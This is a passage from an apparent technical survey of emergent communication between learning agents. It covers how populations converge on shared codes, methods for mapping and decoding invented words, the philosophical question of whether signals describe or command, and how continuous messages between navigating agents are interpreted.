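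When roles are fixed, as in the 25-square task, a researcher can test only whether a pair succeeds. The speaker never moves, so it has no reaction to its own words, and there is no second listener to compare with the first. Testing the other two levels requires several listeners or agents that both speak and listen. Ann and Bob, who use "red" and "blue" in opposite ways, succeed as a pair but fail the other two tests.

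None of the three levels requires agents to choose the same words. People who say "sofa" and people who say "couch" understand each other.

### Perfect scores with opposite codes

Kondylidis and colleagues placed a speaker and a listener in separate rooms. The speaker saw one of two states, red or green, and sent a word. The listener then opened or closed a switch. Each state had one right action, and both agents gained a point if the listener chose it and lost a point otherwise. Neither agent knew which action went with which state, and the speaker never saw what the listener did.

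Every agent played both roles but kept separate, unconnected records for them. As a speaker, it added up the reward each word had earned in each state, and as a listener, it added up the reward each action had earned after each word. Agents could invent words, and they forgot words they hadn't used for 20 rounds. Each group trained for 10,000 rounds, then another 10,000 with new partners, and the researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

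Pairs of agents reached the maximum average reward of 1.00, but their alignment, which measures how similarly they interpret words, was only 0.48. The speaker's intent was met in 49% of rounds, meaning that the speaker would have taken the same action as the listener if it had received its own word. Most runs were far from that average. Kondylidis and colleagues report that the speaker's intent was almost always met in 40% of runs and almost never in another 40%. The standard deviation of 0.49 implies that each group was closer to half of the runs.

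The difference became visible when a third agent joined. Pairs with a shared code could accommodate the newcomer, but pairs with opposite codes usually couldn't, and the average reward ended at 0.80. Groups of three agents that all interacted from the start reached an alignment of 0.98 and had no lasting trouble when a fourth joined. When the researchers kept two of the three agents from interacting with each other, the reward was still 0.99 but alignment was only 0.68.

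### Why a third agent forces agreement

A short derivation, which is not in the paper, explains these results. Let S_i be agent i's speaking rule, which turns states into words, and L_i its listening rule, which turns words into actions. Let f be the correct rule for turning states into actions. When agent i speaks to agent j, they succeed in every state if

L_j ∘ S_i = f

where the circle means applying S_i first and then L_j. This must hold in both directions for every pair that interacts.

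Two agents have to satisfy L_2 ∘ S_1 = f and L_1 ∘ S_2 = f. Neither condition contains both listening rules, so L_1 and L_2 can differ. With two words, each agent can listen in two ways, and its partner can speak to match. There are therefore four perfect arrangements, and the listeners agree in two of them. If training is equally likely to produce each of the four, half of all pairs will end up with a shared code by chance. With three states, actions and words, there are 36 perfect arrangements and only six shared codes, so one pair in six would agree by chance.

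If there are three agents and all of them interact, agent 1 has to succeed with both of the others:

L_2 ∘ S_1 = f = L_3 ∘ S_1

Agents 2 and 3 must therefore act alike on every word that agent 1 sends. Likewise, agents 1 and 3 must act alike on agent 2's words, and agents 1 and 2 on agent 3's. With two states and two words, every speaker must use both words, so all three listening rules are the same. Self-understanding follows, because L_1 ∘ S_1 = L_2 ∘ S_1 = f.

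Now suppose agents 1 and 2 never interact. Both still have to understand agent 3, so L_1 and L_2 agree, but nothing requires L_3 to match them. In half of all groups, agent 3 listens in the opposite way. When agents 1 and 2 meet in such a group, they fail every time even though they use every word identically. Both have learned to speak to an agent that listens differently from themselves.

The derivation also predicts the size of the effects if alignment is defined as the average agreement over all pairs. When agent 3 listens in the opposite way, only one of the three pairs agrees. Averaging these groups with the half that share a code gives an alignment of 0.67. Once everyone interacts, a group with opposite codes fails in a third of its rounds and averages a reward of 0.33, so the average reward over all groups is also 0.67.

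| Training, then change | Alignment after training: predicted | Observed | Reward after change: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, then a third joins | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Three agents, then a fourth joins | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Three agents with one pair apart, then all interact | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Four agents in two groups that interact only with each other, then all interact | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

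The prediction clearly fails in only one case, when a third agent joins a pair. These groups may have avoided the conflict in meanings by inventing words, since their average vocabulary grew from 2.03 to 2.75 words. No agent has already learned a meaning for a new word, so all three can learn the same one.

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared code is guaranteed only if there are at least three agents and all of them interact. The derivation suggests a slightly weaker condition. Any two agents with a partner in common must interpret words the same way, so differences can persist only if the population splits into two groups with no interaction within either group. A connected network can't be split this way if it contains a loop with an odd number of agents. The smallest such loop has three agents, but a ring of five would also guarantee a shared code.

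The argument assumes that there are few spare words and that listeners can't tell who is speaking. With many spare words, an agent could have a private set that nobody else sends, and it may never learn to act on those words itself. A listener that recognises its partners could learn separate meanings for each, and then adding a third agent wouldn't guarantee that the agents mean the same thing by a word.

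### Agents that share a world or know the reward

Separate rooms are an extreme case. If a speaker knows which action is right in each state, it can work out from a reward what the listener did, and then learn to respond to the word as the listener does. Kondylidis and colleagues withheld the reward rule to prevent this inference. Agents that assume they understand each other can also draw the wrong conclusion about the task. Suppose a speaker sends a word in the red state, the listener closes the switch and both gain a point. If the speaker would have opened the switch on hearing that word, it will conclude that opening the switch is the right action in the red state.

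Knowing the reward or sharing a world helps only if the agents' learning uses it. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a 5×5 grid with two items of different value. Each agent could see the value of only one item, and both had to pick up the more valuable one at the same time. After a success, each agent therefore had enough information to infer what its partner had done. At every step, each agent sent its partner one of four symbols.

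The researchers then paired each agent with a copy of itself:

| Training | Similarity of agents' messages | Success with other agents | Success with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.215 | 98.7% | 6.5% |
| Two agents that also practised with copies | 0.598 | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Three agents | 0.527 | 97.7% | 94.4% |

As in the separate rooms, two agents could cooperate almost perfectly without understanding their own words, and adding a third agent fixed this. The first result is less surprising given that the agents' networks had one set of connections for interpreting received symbols and another for choosing which to send. Success with a single partner doesn't require the two sets to match.

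Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also offer a proof that agents in such groups must send similar messages. The proof assumes that an agent performs worse as its partner's messages become less like those of a partner it already succeeds with. This rules out the possibility that agents understand synonyms they don't use themselves. The three agents succeeded almost perfectly with a message similarity of 0.527, which suggests that they did not need to speak alike.

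The basic finding predates these studies. *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (2019) used games between an agent and itself to show that pairs of agents develop incompatible codes, while larger communities can develop a common one.

### Speaking alike in larger populations

Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, measured how often agents choose the same word. In their game, a speaker sends one of 100 words to pick out a picture from a small set, and the listener guesses which one. After a wrong guess, the listener sees the right answer. Every agent plays both roles, and it uses the same internal scores of how well each word fits each picture for both speaking and listening. Listeners also learn to imitate the speaker's choice of word.

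The researchers compared this design with a population in which half the agents only spoke and half only listened. They trained ten agents of each type on photographs of celebrities until they succeeded 95% of the time. Two agents that saw the same scene chose the same word 74% of the time in the two-way population and 16% among the fixed speakers. The fixed-role population also needed about 20 million interactions, compared with 500,000 for the two-way population.

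The fixed-role agents understood one another despite the low figure of 16%. Every listener heard every speaker, so if two speakers had used one word in conflicting ways for the same scene, a listener would have failed with at least one of them. But speakers could use different words for the same picture, and the researchers found that they relied on different parts of the vocabulary, so the listeners had in effect learned many synonyms. A researcher who compared only what the agents said would greatly underestimate how well they understood one another.

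Synonyms make a code harder for newcomers to learn. In a game about colours, a new listener joined trained populations of 100 agents. The listener needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95% success if the population had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 with the strongest imitation. Population size mattered much less. With equal training per agent, two agents chose the same word 91% to 92% of the time in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, though success fell from 99% to 96%.

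### Comparing listener maps

The most direct test of listener agreement is to compare two agents' listener maps square by square. Some arrows will match whatever the word, and a simple score corrects for this:

G = (share of matches with the same word) − (share of matches with different words)

For the first part, the researcher gives both agents the same word on the same square and checks whether they prefer the same move. For the second, the agents receive different words. Two agents that ignore words score 0. If two agents match on 80% of squares with the same word and on 75% with different words, G is 0.05, so the word explains little of their agreement. Ann and Bob would score −1 because they agree only when their words differ. A negative score suggests opposite codes, which a researcher couldn't tell from unrelated ones by only counting matches.

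Two agents that agree perfectly may still score less than 1, because two words can lead to the same move on some squares. Scoring an agent against itself gives the highest value to expect. As with any listener map, it is best to leave out near-ties and rarely visited squares.

### Reversing roles

Pairing an agent with its own copy tests whether it understands its own words, but it can also change how well the two agents coordinate their moves. Both copies may wait for the other to move first, or head for the same side of the grid. Such failures could explain some of the drop in success to 6.5% in the foraging game. To test whether the words caused the drop, a researcher could keep the two copies, replace each one's outgoing symbols with those its usual partner would have sent in the same position, and see whether success recovers.

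Measuring whether the speaker's intent was met avoids this problem, because it only requires giving an agent its own word and recording which action it prefers, without playing out the game. In a navigation task, this would mean drawing a listener map for the speaker and checking whether the route on that map leads to the goal the speaker had when it sent the word. The test works only for agents that have learned to act on words.

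### Swapping partners

The result of a partner swap depends on where the new partner comes from. Agents from separately trained teams will usually fail when paired, even if the members of each team share a code perfectly, because the codes are arbitrary.

Researchers call this kind of swap cross-play, and it is the usual way to test whether agents can cooperate with partners they have never met (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026). In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) asked whether the test is too easy when all the agents come from the same program. They compared it with a stricter test that also varied the details of the program, and found the usual test a reasonable substitute, at least for a popular training method called Other-Play. Cross-play is a good test of compatibility with strangers, but failing it is not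 evidence that teammates misunderstand each other.

In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) paired a speaker that heard sounds with a listener that saw pictures, then gave the speaker a new listener from a team that used only sound. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 9.2%, no better than guessing. Two passes through the training data raised it to 53.3% and 100 passes to 84.2%, while accuracy with the original listener dropped to 71.2%. It isn't clear how much of the old code the new pair kept, because the study gives no learning curve for a pair starting from scratch.

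After 15 passes, the speaker reached 75.4% and 77.7% accuracy with the two listeners. Its accuracy with the new listener rose sharply after the first exchange of messages. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the speaker may use this exchange to identify its partner and adjust its code. If so, agents that can reply to each other may be able to keep separate codes for different partners, and the argument about a third agent would not apply to them.

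A better test of shared meaning within a population is to pair agents that trained with the same partners but never with each other. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues did this with 15 agents in a ring, each trained only with its two neighbours. If the agents had also practised with copies of themselves, success declined gradually with distance around the ring. Without that practice, an agent's messages could resemble those of a non-neighbour more than those of a neighbour. The derivation explains this, since two agents that speak to the same listener have to suit that listener rather than each other.

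Another option is to bring in a newcomer and let it learn. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that had to treat a fictional alien. One agent could see the symptoms and another knew the remedies, and a tight character limit pushed them to invent abbreviations. After 14 rounds, a newcomer replaced the agent that saw the symptoms. The newcomer had seen the messages and actions from up to ten earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair agreed on its code.

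Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, but results varied widely between codes. In examples the researchers selected, the success rate rose from 84.8% for the original pair to 97.0% with a newcomer for one GPT-5.4 code, and fell from 93.9% to 54.5% for one Claude Opus 4.7 code. These percentages match counts out of 33 rounds, so the rise could easily be chance, but the fall is too large to explain that way. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that the original pair misunderstood each other, because a code that both agents understand perfectly can still be hard to learn from examples.

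These newcomers could also ask what a code meant, for example by sending "P7?". They asked more often about codes like "P7", which have no meaningful parts, than about codes like "12s" for 12 seconds. Newcomers who saw more of the history asked fewer questions about codes like "12s", but no fewer about codes like "P7". Agents in simpler games have no way to ask, so they can only discover a misunderstanding when it lowers their reward.

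### Agents that perceive the world differently

Agents that perceive the world differently may have no common set of distinctions for words to express. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) showed the same photographs to two agents with different vision networks. The agents earned no reward for communicating. One agent proposed a sequence of symbols for a photograph, and the other tended to accept the proposal if it fitted its own view of the photograph better than the sequence it would have used.

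| Vision networks | Similarity of the agents' vision | Similarity of their codes | Finding the right picture among ten from the other agent's symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 0.94 | 75.5% |
| Large and small versions of one network | 0.42 | 0.87 | 62.0% |
| Two different kinds of network | 0.07 | 0.67 | 35.5% |

With moderately different vision, the agents shared 39% fewer sequences, but those they shared were about as specific as before. With very different vision, they shared fewer still, and each shared sequence covered a broader mix of pictures. The agents also became unequal at understanding each other. In a test of matching symbols to a given picture, one agent succeeded with its partner's symbols 70% of the time and the other only 48%. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference. There were only three runs per condition, so the general trend is more reliable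 than the exact figures.

Agreement alone doesn't show that two agents are communicating, since agents that used one word for everything would agree perfectly but convey no information. In a control experiment where listeners accepted every proposal, the similarity of the codes was still 0.77, but the agents used only three or four different sequences, compared with about 91 under the normal rule. They found the right picture 15.8% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

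Agents can also agree because they perceive things similarly, rather than because they communicate. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught agents the same nonsense words using different example pictures, which all the agents processed with the same vision network. The agents converged on a shared vocabulary, but a comparison with agents that received no feedback from one another showed that most of the vocabulary's stability came from their common perception. Studies of shared meaning therefore need a baseline of agents that never communicated.

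*Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents with and without communication. The agents invented labels for recordings of emotional speech combined with simulated bodily signals. Their agreement was about 0 without communication and 0.51 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The similarity of their internal representations barely changed.

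In another version, the researchers reversed one agent's bodily reaction to happy recordings, making it unpleasant instead of pleasant. Agreement on labels was almost as high, at 0.49. Agents can thus largely agree on when to use a label even if the bodily states behind it are opposite. Comparing labels recording by recording would not show this difference, but a speaker map plotting each agent's labels against its own bodily signals could.

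## What behaviour leaves undecided about meaning

Several English translations may fit a word even after a researcher has drawn every map for it and shown, by swapping it for other words, that it changes what the listener does. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025) gives the example of a speaker guiding a listener to a star on a grid. One speaker's message means "Go up!" and another's means "Go to tile 9!" If the star is on tile 9 and the listener happens to go up first, it makes the same moves in both cases.

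The messages differ in how much choice they leave the listener. A listener told to go to tile 9 can usually take any of several shortest paths, whereas one told "Go up!" can take only paths that begin upwards. A speaker also needs only four words to name the directions, but 25 to name the tiles of a 5×5 grid.

### When two codes are the same

Cope and McBurney define two kinds of equivalence between teams. Teams have the same environment-level strategy if they take the same actions in the world whatever the agents observe. They also have the same communication-level strategy if a one-to-one relabelling φ turns one speaker's words into the other's:

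word_A(o) = φ(word_B(o)) for every observation o

The speakers with four and 25 words fail this test, because no one-to-one relabelling can match four words with 25.

Teams can act identically and still use different codes. Suppose the listener starts in the centre and the goal is either one or two squares above it. One team uses a single word for both goals, and another uses a different word for each. Both listeners go up until the round ends, so someone who saw only the moves couldn't tell how many words each team used.

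If two codes match after relabelling, their speakers group the goals in the same way, and a speaker map shows that grouping. But even a complete speaker map may not determine how to translate the words. If the listener always starts in the centre, one speaker might have a word for each tile and another a word for each route, such as "up, up, left". With one route per tile, relabelling turns either code into the other, so Cope and McBurney's definition treats them as the same code. Any difference between "tile" and "route" has to come from what the listener would do on squares it doesn't normally reach.

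### Working back from moves to goals

The paper's main problem is harder than reading a map. An observer knows the layout and sees the words and moves, but not the goal or the listener's position. The observer assumes that the agents act optimally and works backwards:

1. For each recorded round, try every square where the listener could have started.
2. If an optimal listener could have made the recorded moves from that square, list the goals that would explain them.
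3. Keep only the goals that are on the list for every round with the same word.

In Cope and McBurney's example, which fits a 4×4 grid, the listener receives a word and goes right, right and up. The goal must then be in the two rightmost columns and the top three rows, which leaves six of the 16 squares. If the listener later receives the same word and goes left and up, the goal can't be in the rightmost column, which leaves three squares. If it goes down twice in another round, the goal must be in the bottom two rows, and only one square fits all three rounds.

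This narrowing depends on the listener starting from different squares. If it always began on the same unknown square, every round would take it two squares right and one up, and six possible goals would remain no matter how long the observer watched.

The observer also needs the right idea of optimal behaviour. With Kajić and colleagues' four-word codes, the listener swept through a region because the word didn't identify the goal. A listener that knew its goal would never go left and later right in an open room, so an observer who assumed the listener knew its goal would find no goal that explained the sweep.

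Checking every optimal policy is impractical in large tasks, so Cope and McBurney trained a neural network to make the inference without giving it the true goals. The network predicts the goal from the word, and the listener's starting square from the word and the moves. A simulated agent then plays the round using the predicted goal and starting square, and training adjusts the predictions until the simulated moves match the recorded ones.

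On a 5×5 grid, this decoder found the right square for 12 of the 25 goals, while a random guess would be right 4% of the time. It was one step off for another 12 goals and up to two steps off for the last one. The near misses may reflect an ambiguity in the data. A decoder that places both the goal and the listener one square too high can reproduce the moves in about four-fifths of rounds, because the mistake shows only when the listener starts in the top row.

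However, the test conditions favoured the method. The researchers gave each goal its own synthetic word instead of letting agents invent a code. The recorded moves came from the same trained policy that the decoder used in its simulations, so the decoder's assumption about the listener was correct by design. The speaker and listener also observed nothing in common, so no shared context could change a word's meaning. The method hasn't yet been tested on the ambiguous words that agents often develop.

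### Uniform and converging arrows

A researcher with access to the listener's network can test the two translations directly. If a word means "go up", the arrows on its listener map should point up everywhere. If it means "go to this square", they should point towards that square from wherever they are on the map.

Two scores make the comparison precise. Let U be the largest share of squares with the same arrow. For a candidate destination, count the share of other squares whose arrow shortens the walk to it, and let C be the highest share that any candidate achieves. In an open 5×5 room, the scores would be:

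| Meaning of the word | U | C |
|---|---|---|
| "Go up" | 1 | 0.83 |
| "Go to the centre" | at most 0.42 | 1 |
| "Go to the middle of the top row" | up to 0.83 | 1 |

A destination in the centre is easy to recognise, because going up is wrong on 14 of the other 24 squares. A destination in the top row is much harder to recognise, because going up is a good move on all 20 squares below that row. If the listener breaks ties in favour of going up, all 20 will have upward arrows, and only the other four squares in the top row can show whether it is heading for a place rather than just going up.

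A fixed starting point weakens the test further. In the 25-square task, the listener starts in the centre and the round ends at the goal. If a word stands for the middle square of the top row, a listener that follows its preferences chooses a move on only two squares, the centre and the one above it. It should go up from both whether the word means "go up", "take two steps up" or "go to that square". The arrows on the other squares, including the four that would distinguish these meanings, depend on exploration and extrapolation.

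Starting the trained listener on new squares runs into the same problem. Training with random starts would give every arrow a proper basis, but the agents would then need a different code, and the researcher would be interpreting that one instead. A speaker that sees only the goal can't know whether a randomly placed listener should go up or down, so its words would have to refer to places or regions.

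Changing the start, the walls or the goal after training can separate more readings. In the last column of this table, the researcher moves the goal but keeps sending the old word:

| Reading | New starting square | New wall across the usual path | Goal moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Makes the same move everywhere | Pushes against the wall | Continues to the edge |
| Destination | Heads for the same square | Goes around the wall | Stays near the old goal |
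| Route | Repeats its usual moves or rejoins its usual path | Gets stuck | Follows the path to its end |
| Region | Enters the region and searches it | Finds another way in | Searches the rest of the region |

These predictions assume that the listener can respond to the change. The listener in the 25-square task observes its own square but not the walls, so it would push against a new wall whatever the word meant. The wall test therefore needs a listener that can see walls and has trained in several layouts. Moving the goal has a similar problem when a word stands for one square, because the round has always ended at that square and the listener has never had to decide what to do next.

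### Does a word describe or command?

Even a perfect set of converging arrows is consistent with translating the word as either "the goal is at the top left" or "go to the top left". A listener that earns reward only at the goal should respond to the description and the order in the same way.

Lewis noticed this ambiguity in his signalling games. Huttegger (2007) explains in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* that Lewis classified signals by which side has to deliberate. A signal is indicative, or descriptive, if the speaker just reports what it observes and the listener works out what to do. It is imperative if the speaker works out the right act and the listener just does it. A signal that fits both descriptions is neutral.

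Huttegger argues that the basic game has too little structure for this test, because a perfect code ties each word to both a state and an act. He therefore adds a second decision, in which each player chooses whether to deliberate. In one state, the players earn a reward only if the speaker deliberates, the listener doesn't, and the listener picks the right act. In the other state, the listener has to deliberate instead of the speaker. Every simulated population reached a perfect code with one imperative word and one indicative word.

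The rewards in this model directly favour that outcome, so the simulations show that the distinction can evolve where it is useful. Huttegger suggests that it is useful to some animals. Vervet monkeys run up trees at once when they hear a leopard alarm, but stand up and look around when they hear a snake alarm. In the 25-square task, deliberation has no effect on reward, so the rewards favour neither kind of word.

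In 2011, Kevin Zollman proposed an information-based test for whether a word is indicative or imperative, which Chen (2025) describes in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*. A speaker has two listeners that must take different acts, and the state determines which listener takes which act. In one solution, the speaker sends both listeners the same word, and they respond differently. The word identifies the state but not the act, so Zollman counts it as indicative. In another solution, the speaker sends each listener a different word, and both listeners would respond to a given word in the same way. Each word identifies an act but not the state, so it is imperative. Huttegger's words fail this test because each identifies both the state and the act.

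The squares on a listener map can stand in for Zollman's two listeners. In the corridor with treasure in the middle or at the ends, word A sent the listener right on one square and left on another, so it would be indicative. A word that sent the listener the same way on every square would be imperative. Counts pooled across squares can hide the effect of an indicative word, so a researcher should check individual squares before deciding that the listener ignores it.

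Chen's own criterion is whether the message alone determines the right act or the listener needs further information. In Chen's game, the speaker sends two symbols, and the listener also observes something the speaker can't see. In some perfect codes, one symbol reports a fact and the other marks whether that fact determines the right act. Simulated agents that learned a perfect code developed this clean division about a third of the time. Chen accepts that the marker could equally be reporting a second fact, in which case the whole message is descriptive.

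Franke, in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012), questions whether such tests capture the distinction. Franke prefers the criteria linguists use to tell clause types apart across languages, and argues that giving an order also depends on norms. The linguistic criteria are hard to apply to a code of single symbols, which has no grammar to inspect.

Ward (2026) argues that directive states must help a system achieve an outcome under varying conditions and must not be tied to any particular behaviour. A word that makes the listener move the same way everywhere would not qualify, although it is the clearest case of a command under Zollman and Chen's tests. A word that still brought the listener to one place from new starting squares and around new walls would be a better candidate. The same listener map can therefore get opposite labels under the two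 definitions.

### Signals that do both

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) argues that many simple signals are descriptions and commands at once. A signal is directive if its function is to guide the listener into bringing something about, and descriptive if the listener's usual response succeeds only when some condition holds. Millikan uses "function" to mean, roughly, the effect that explains why the signal has stayed in use.

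A hen's food call meets both conditions. It brings the chicks to the food, and it helps them only if there is food. Millikan assumes that the call leads the chicks straight to action, without their first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat. A word in the 25-square task is similar, with reward in place of natural selection. The agents keep using it because it gets the listener to the goal, and it succeeds only if the goal is where the listener goes.

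Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's definitions make every representation both descriptive and imperative. If so, finding that an invented word is both would not distinguish it from any other representation.

Millikan's discussion of bees suggests a more informative test. Bees may mark the location of nectar on a mental map, but if all they do with the mark is fly there, Millikan counts the mark as both descriptive and directive. A researcher could give a navigating listener a second use for its words by adding a cue to either seek or avoid the marked square. During training, one word would appear only with the "seek" cue. If the listener avoided the right square the first time that word came with the "avoid" cue, it would be using the word as information about a place, separately from its goal there.

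Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, question the need to choose a single meaning for a word. On their view, a full account of the sender's and receiver's policies, including what they achieve and why they exist, leaves nothing else to explain. Several relations between a word and the world can be worth describing, and none has to be *the* meaning.

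Their example is a sensory system that can't tell flies from harmless specks. Its signal carries the information "fly or speck", but the response succeeds only if there is a fly. The three-word code in the Pong layout could have the same structure, because a word that covers the whole left side reliably gets the listener to only part of it. Predicting the speaker then requires the meaning "left", while predicting the listener requires the narrower description. Translating a word by the belief it would give a listener already favours the descriptive reading.

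It is reasonable to accept both a description and a command as translations of the same word, but not every translation is equally good. "Go up" and "go to tile 9" predict different moves on some squares, so evidence can rule one out.

### Human concepts in the labels

An English label can also introduce a concept that the agents don't have. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) studied the photograph game in which agents could also communicate about random noise. The speaker and listener saw two photographs of different kinds of object, from 463 categories. The speaker knew which photograph was the target and sent one of 100 symbols, and the listener had to pick it. In a harder version, the agents saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object, which was meant to make them communicate about the objects themselves. An earlier study had found preliminary evidence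 that this worked.

Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similarly each agent's network represented every pair of photographs, then correlated these similarities between the agents. They also compared these similarities with those in the agents' input, which came from a vision network trained to recognise objects.

| Version and outcome | Runs | Speaker and listener | Speaker and input | Listener and input |
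|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Successful agents came to agree closely with each other, but not with the network that recognised objects. In the version with the same photographs, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the speaker's network. For a cabin and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94. Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that agents have to drift away from the input to communicate. The version with different photographs doesn't support this, since its successful agents were slightly closer to the input than those that failed.

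When random numbers replaced the photographs, agents trained on the same photographs picked the right item 95% of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. Object categories may still have influenced the agents when they saw real photographs. In the harder version, with different photographs, the speaker's network represented pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, as somewhat more similar than they were in the input.

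The noise also showed how the agents used their symbols. When the researchers swapped the target within a pair, the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. The speaker seemed to be comparing the two items, perhaps sending one symbol for whichever had more of some feature. If so, the same photograph could get different symbols depending on what it was paired with, and looking for an object common to all of a symbol's targets would miss the comparison that the symbol expressed.

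*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) varied agents' visual processing to see how this changed their codes. It points out that earlier agents usually relied on a fixed vision network, so the results concerned how their language related to that input rather than how they perceived it. More recently, Ochiai and colleagues found that agents with very different vision shared fewer symbol sequences, which also suggests that a code depends on how its users perceive the world.

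This mistake is less likely with navigation maps because a researcher can test every goal, but the researcher can still read too much into the results when labelling them. Kajić and colleagues' label "upper left room" describes the squares that share a word, yet the speaker received no information about walls or rooms. "Squares the listener reaches by going left and then up" might fit equally well. To distinguish between these labels, researchers could train new teams in a layout where one square in that room is quickest to reach through a second door. If the speaker used the same word for that square as for others on the way to the second door, "room" would be the wrong label.

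## Spatial interpretation in 3D scenes and with continuous messages

The maps described so far depend on a short list of places and a short list of words. Researchers have neither list when an agent moves through a building and receives vectors of numbers as messages.

A robot that moves forward 0.25 metres at a time and turns by 30° can face 12 directions. In a room ten metres square, a 0.25-metre grid has about 1,600 positions, which gives about 19,200 combinations of position and heading. The true number is higher, because a step taken at 30° leaves the grid. Objects that move add many more states. In *A Cordial Sync*, Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2020) trained two agents to carry a television through a simulated living room, and counted 404,480 states for each location of the television.

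The network's input is a camera image, so a researcher also can't enter a location directly. They have to render the view from each spot in a simulator or drive a real robot there. Both the view and the compass direction of a left turn depend on the robot's heading.

Messages are just as hard to list. If a message has two numbers and a researcher tries ten values of each, there are 100 messages to test. Jain and colleagues' agents send 16 numbers, which gives ten million billion combinations. The language models in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* send 512 numbers. Most researchers have therefore collected samples of messages from normal play and looked for patterns in them.

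### Messages that made cars brake

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gives an early example, a system called CommNet that controlled cars crossing a junction on a 14×14 grid. Each car could advance or brake. It saw only the squares next to it and received the average of the vectors the other cars sent.

The researchers plotted these vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Many vectors were close to zero, as if the cars were usually silent, but others formed distinct clusters. The researchers then ran the simulation with only two cars, so that each received exactly what the other sent, and recorded both cars' locations whenever one braked.

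For three of the clusters, they marked where the sender was and where the other car braked. Each cluster corresponded to one or two sender locations, and to braking at places where the cars might otherwise have collided. The plot is both a speaker map and a rough listener map. But it shows only which messages, locations and braking occurred together, and it leaves out any cases where the same vector arrived and neither car braked.

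A separate map of braking over the whole grid showed that cars coming from the left never gave way. Cars from other directions could learn that rule without messages, so some of the coordination may not have depended on the vectors.

### An oracle and a navigator

Patel, Wani and colleagues carried out the main early study in realistic 3D scenes, *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents*. A navigator moves through scans of real buildings to find coloured cylinders in a set order. It receives colour and depth images and the colour of its current goal. An oracle can't move, but it is given a map of the walls and goals, along with the navigator's position and heading. The navigator must declare when it has found each goal, and the episode fails if it does so in the wrong place.

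At every step, both agents send an opening message at the same time, and then both send a reply. The navigator's reply has no effect, because the oracle takes no actions. Patel and colleagues compared two types of message:

- A free vector is a pair of numbers that can take any value.
- A weighted-word message gives each word in a small vocabulary a probability, such as 0.8 for word 1 and 0.2 for word 2. The listener has a stored vector for each word and averages them using these weights.

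The researchers also tried to train agents to choose a single word, but failed. Each agent learned separate stored vectors for the opening message and the reply, so the same weights could mean different things in each.

These are the results for episodes with three goals:

| Set-up | Share of goals found | Same, adjusted for length of path |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 26% | 16% |
| Random free vectors | 28% | 18% |
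| Random word weights | 24% | 16% |
| Free vectors | 63% | 39% |
| Weighted words | 70% | 50% |
| Single agent with the map | 70% | 52% |

Weighted words did better than free vectors even though they could carry less information. With two words, the weights add up to 1, so a single number determines the whole message.

### Plotting messages against colour and position

Patel and colleagues first plotted the navigator's opening message against the colour of its goal. Free vectors differed between colours but were close for similar colours such as red and pink. A simple classifier identified the colour from the message's two numbers 69.7% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing among eight colours.

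For weighted words, the researchers divided the weight on word 1 into three ranges, with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.8, and treated each range as a symbol. The navigator used one symbol for red, white and black goals and another for the other five colours. A classifier predicted the symbol from the colour almost perfectly. This accuracy is higher than the 69.7%, but the two figures measure prediction in opposite directions. If the colours are equally common, someone who sees only the symbol can guess the colour correctly just a quarter of the time, because the best guess is right one time in three for the smaller group and one in five for the larger.

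This ambiguity affected the oracle's reply. When an episode had two goals from different colour groups, the oracle could tell which one the navigator was looking for. In these episodes, a classifier predicted the reply's symbol from the current goal's position with 84% accuracy, compared with 76% when both goals were in the same group. The difference suggests the oracle used the navigator's message.

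To interpret the reply, the researchers drew a map with the navigator at the centre, facing up, and marked where the goal was each time the oracle sent a message. With free vectors, one number was higher when the goal was further behind the navigator, and the other was highest when the goal was close in front. With weighted words, the three symbols corresponded to goals behind the navigator, close in front of it and further in front. In single-goal episodes, a classifier correctly predicted the symbol from the goal's position 89% of the time for the reply and 83% for the opening message, compared with 33% for guessing.

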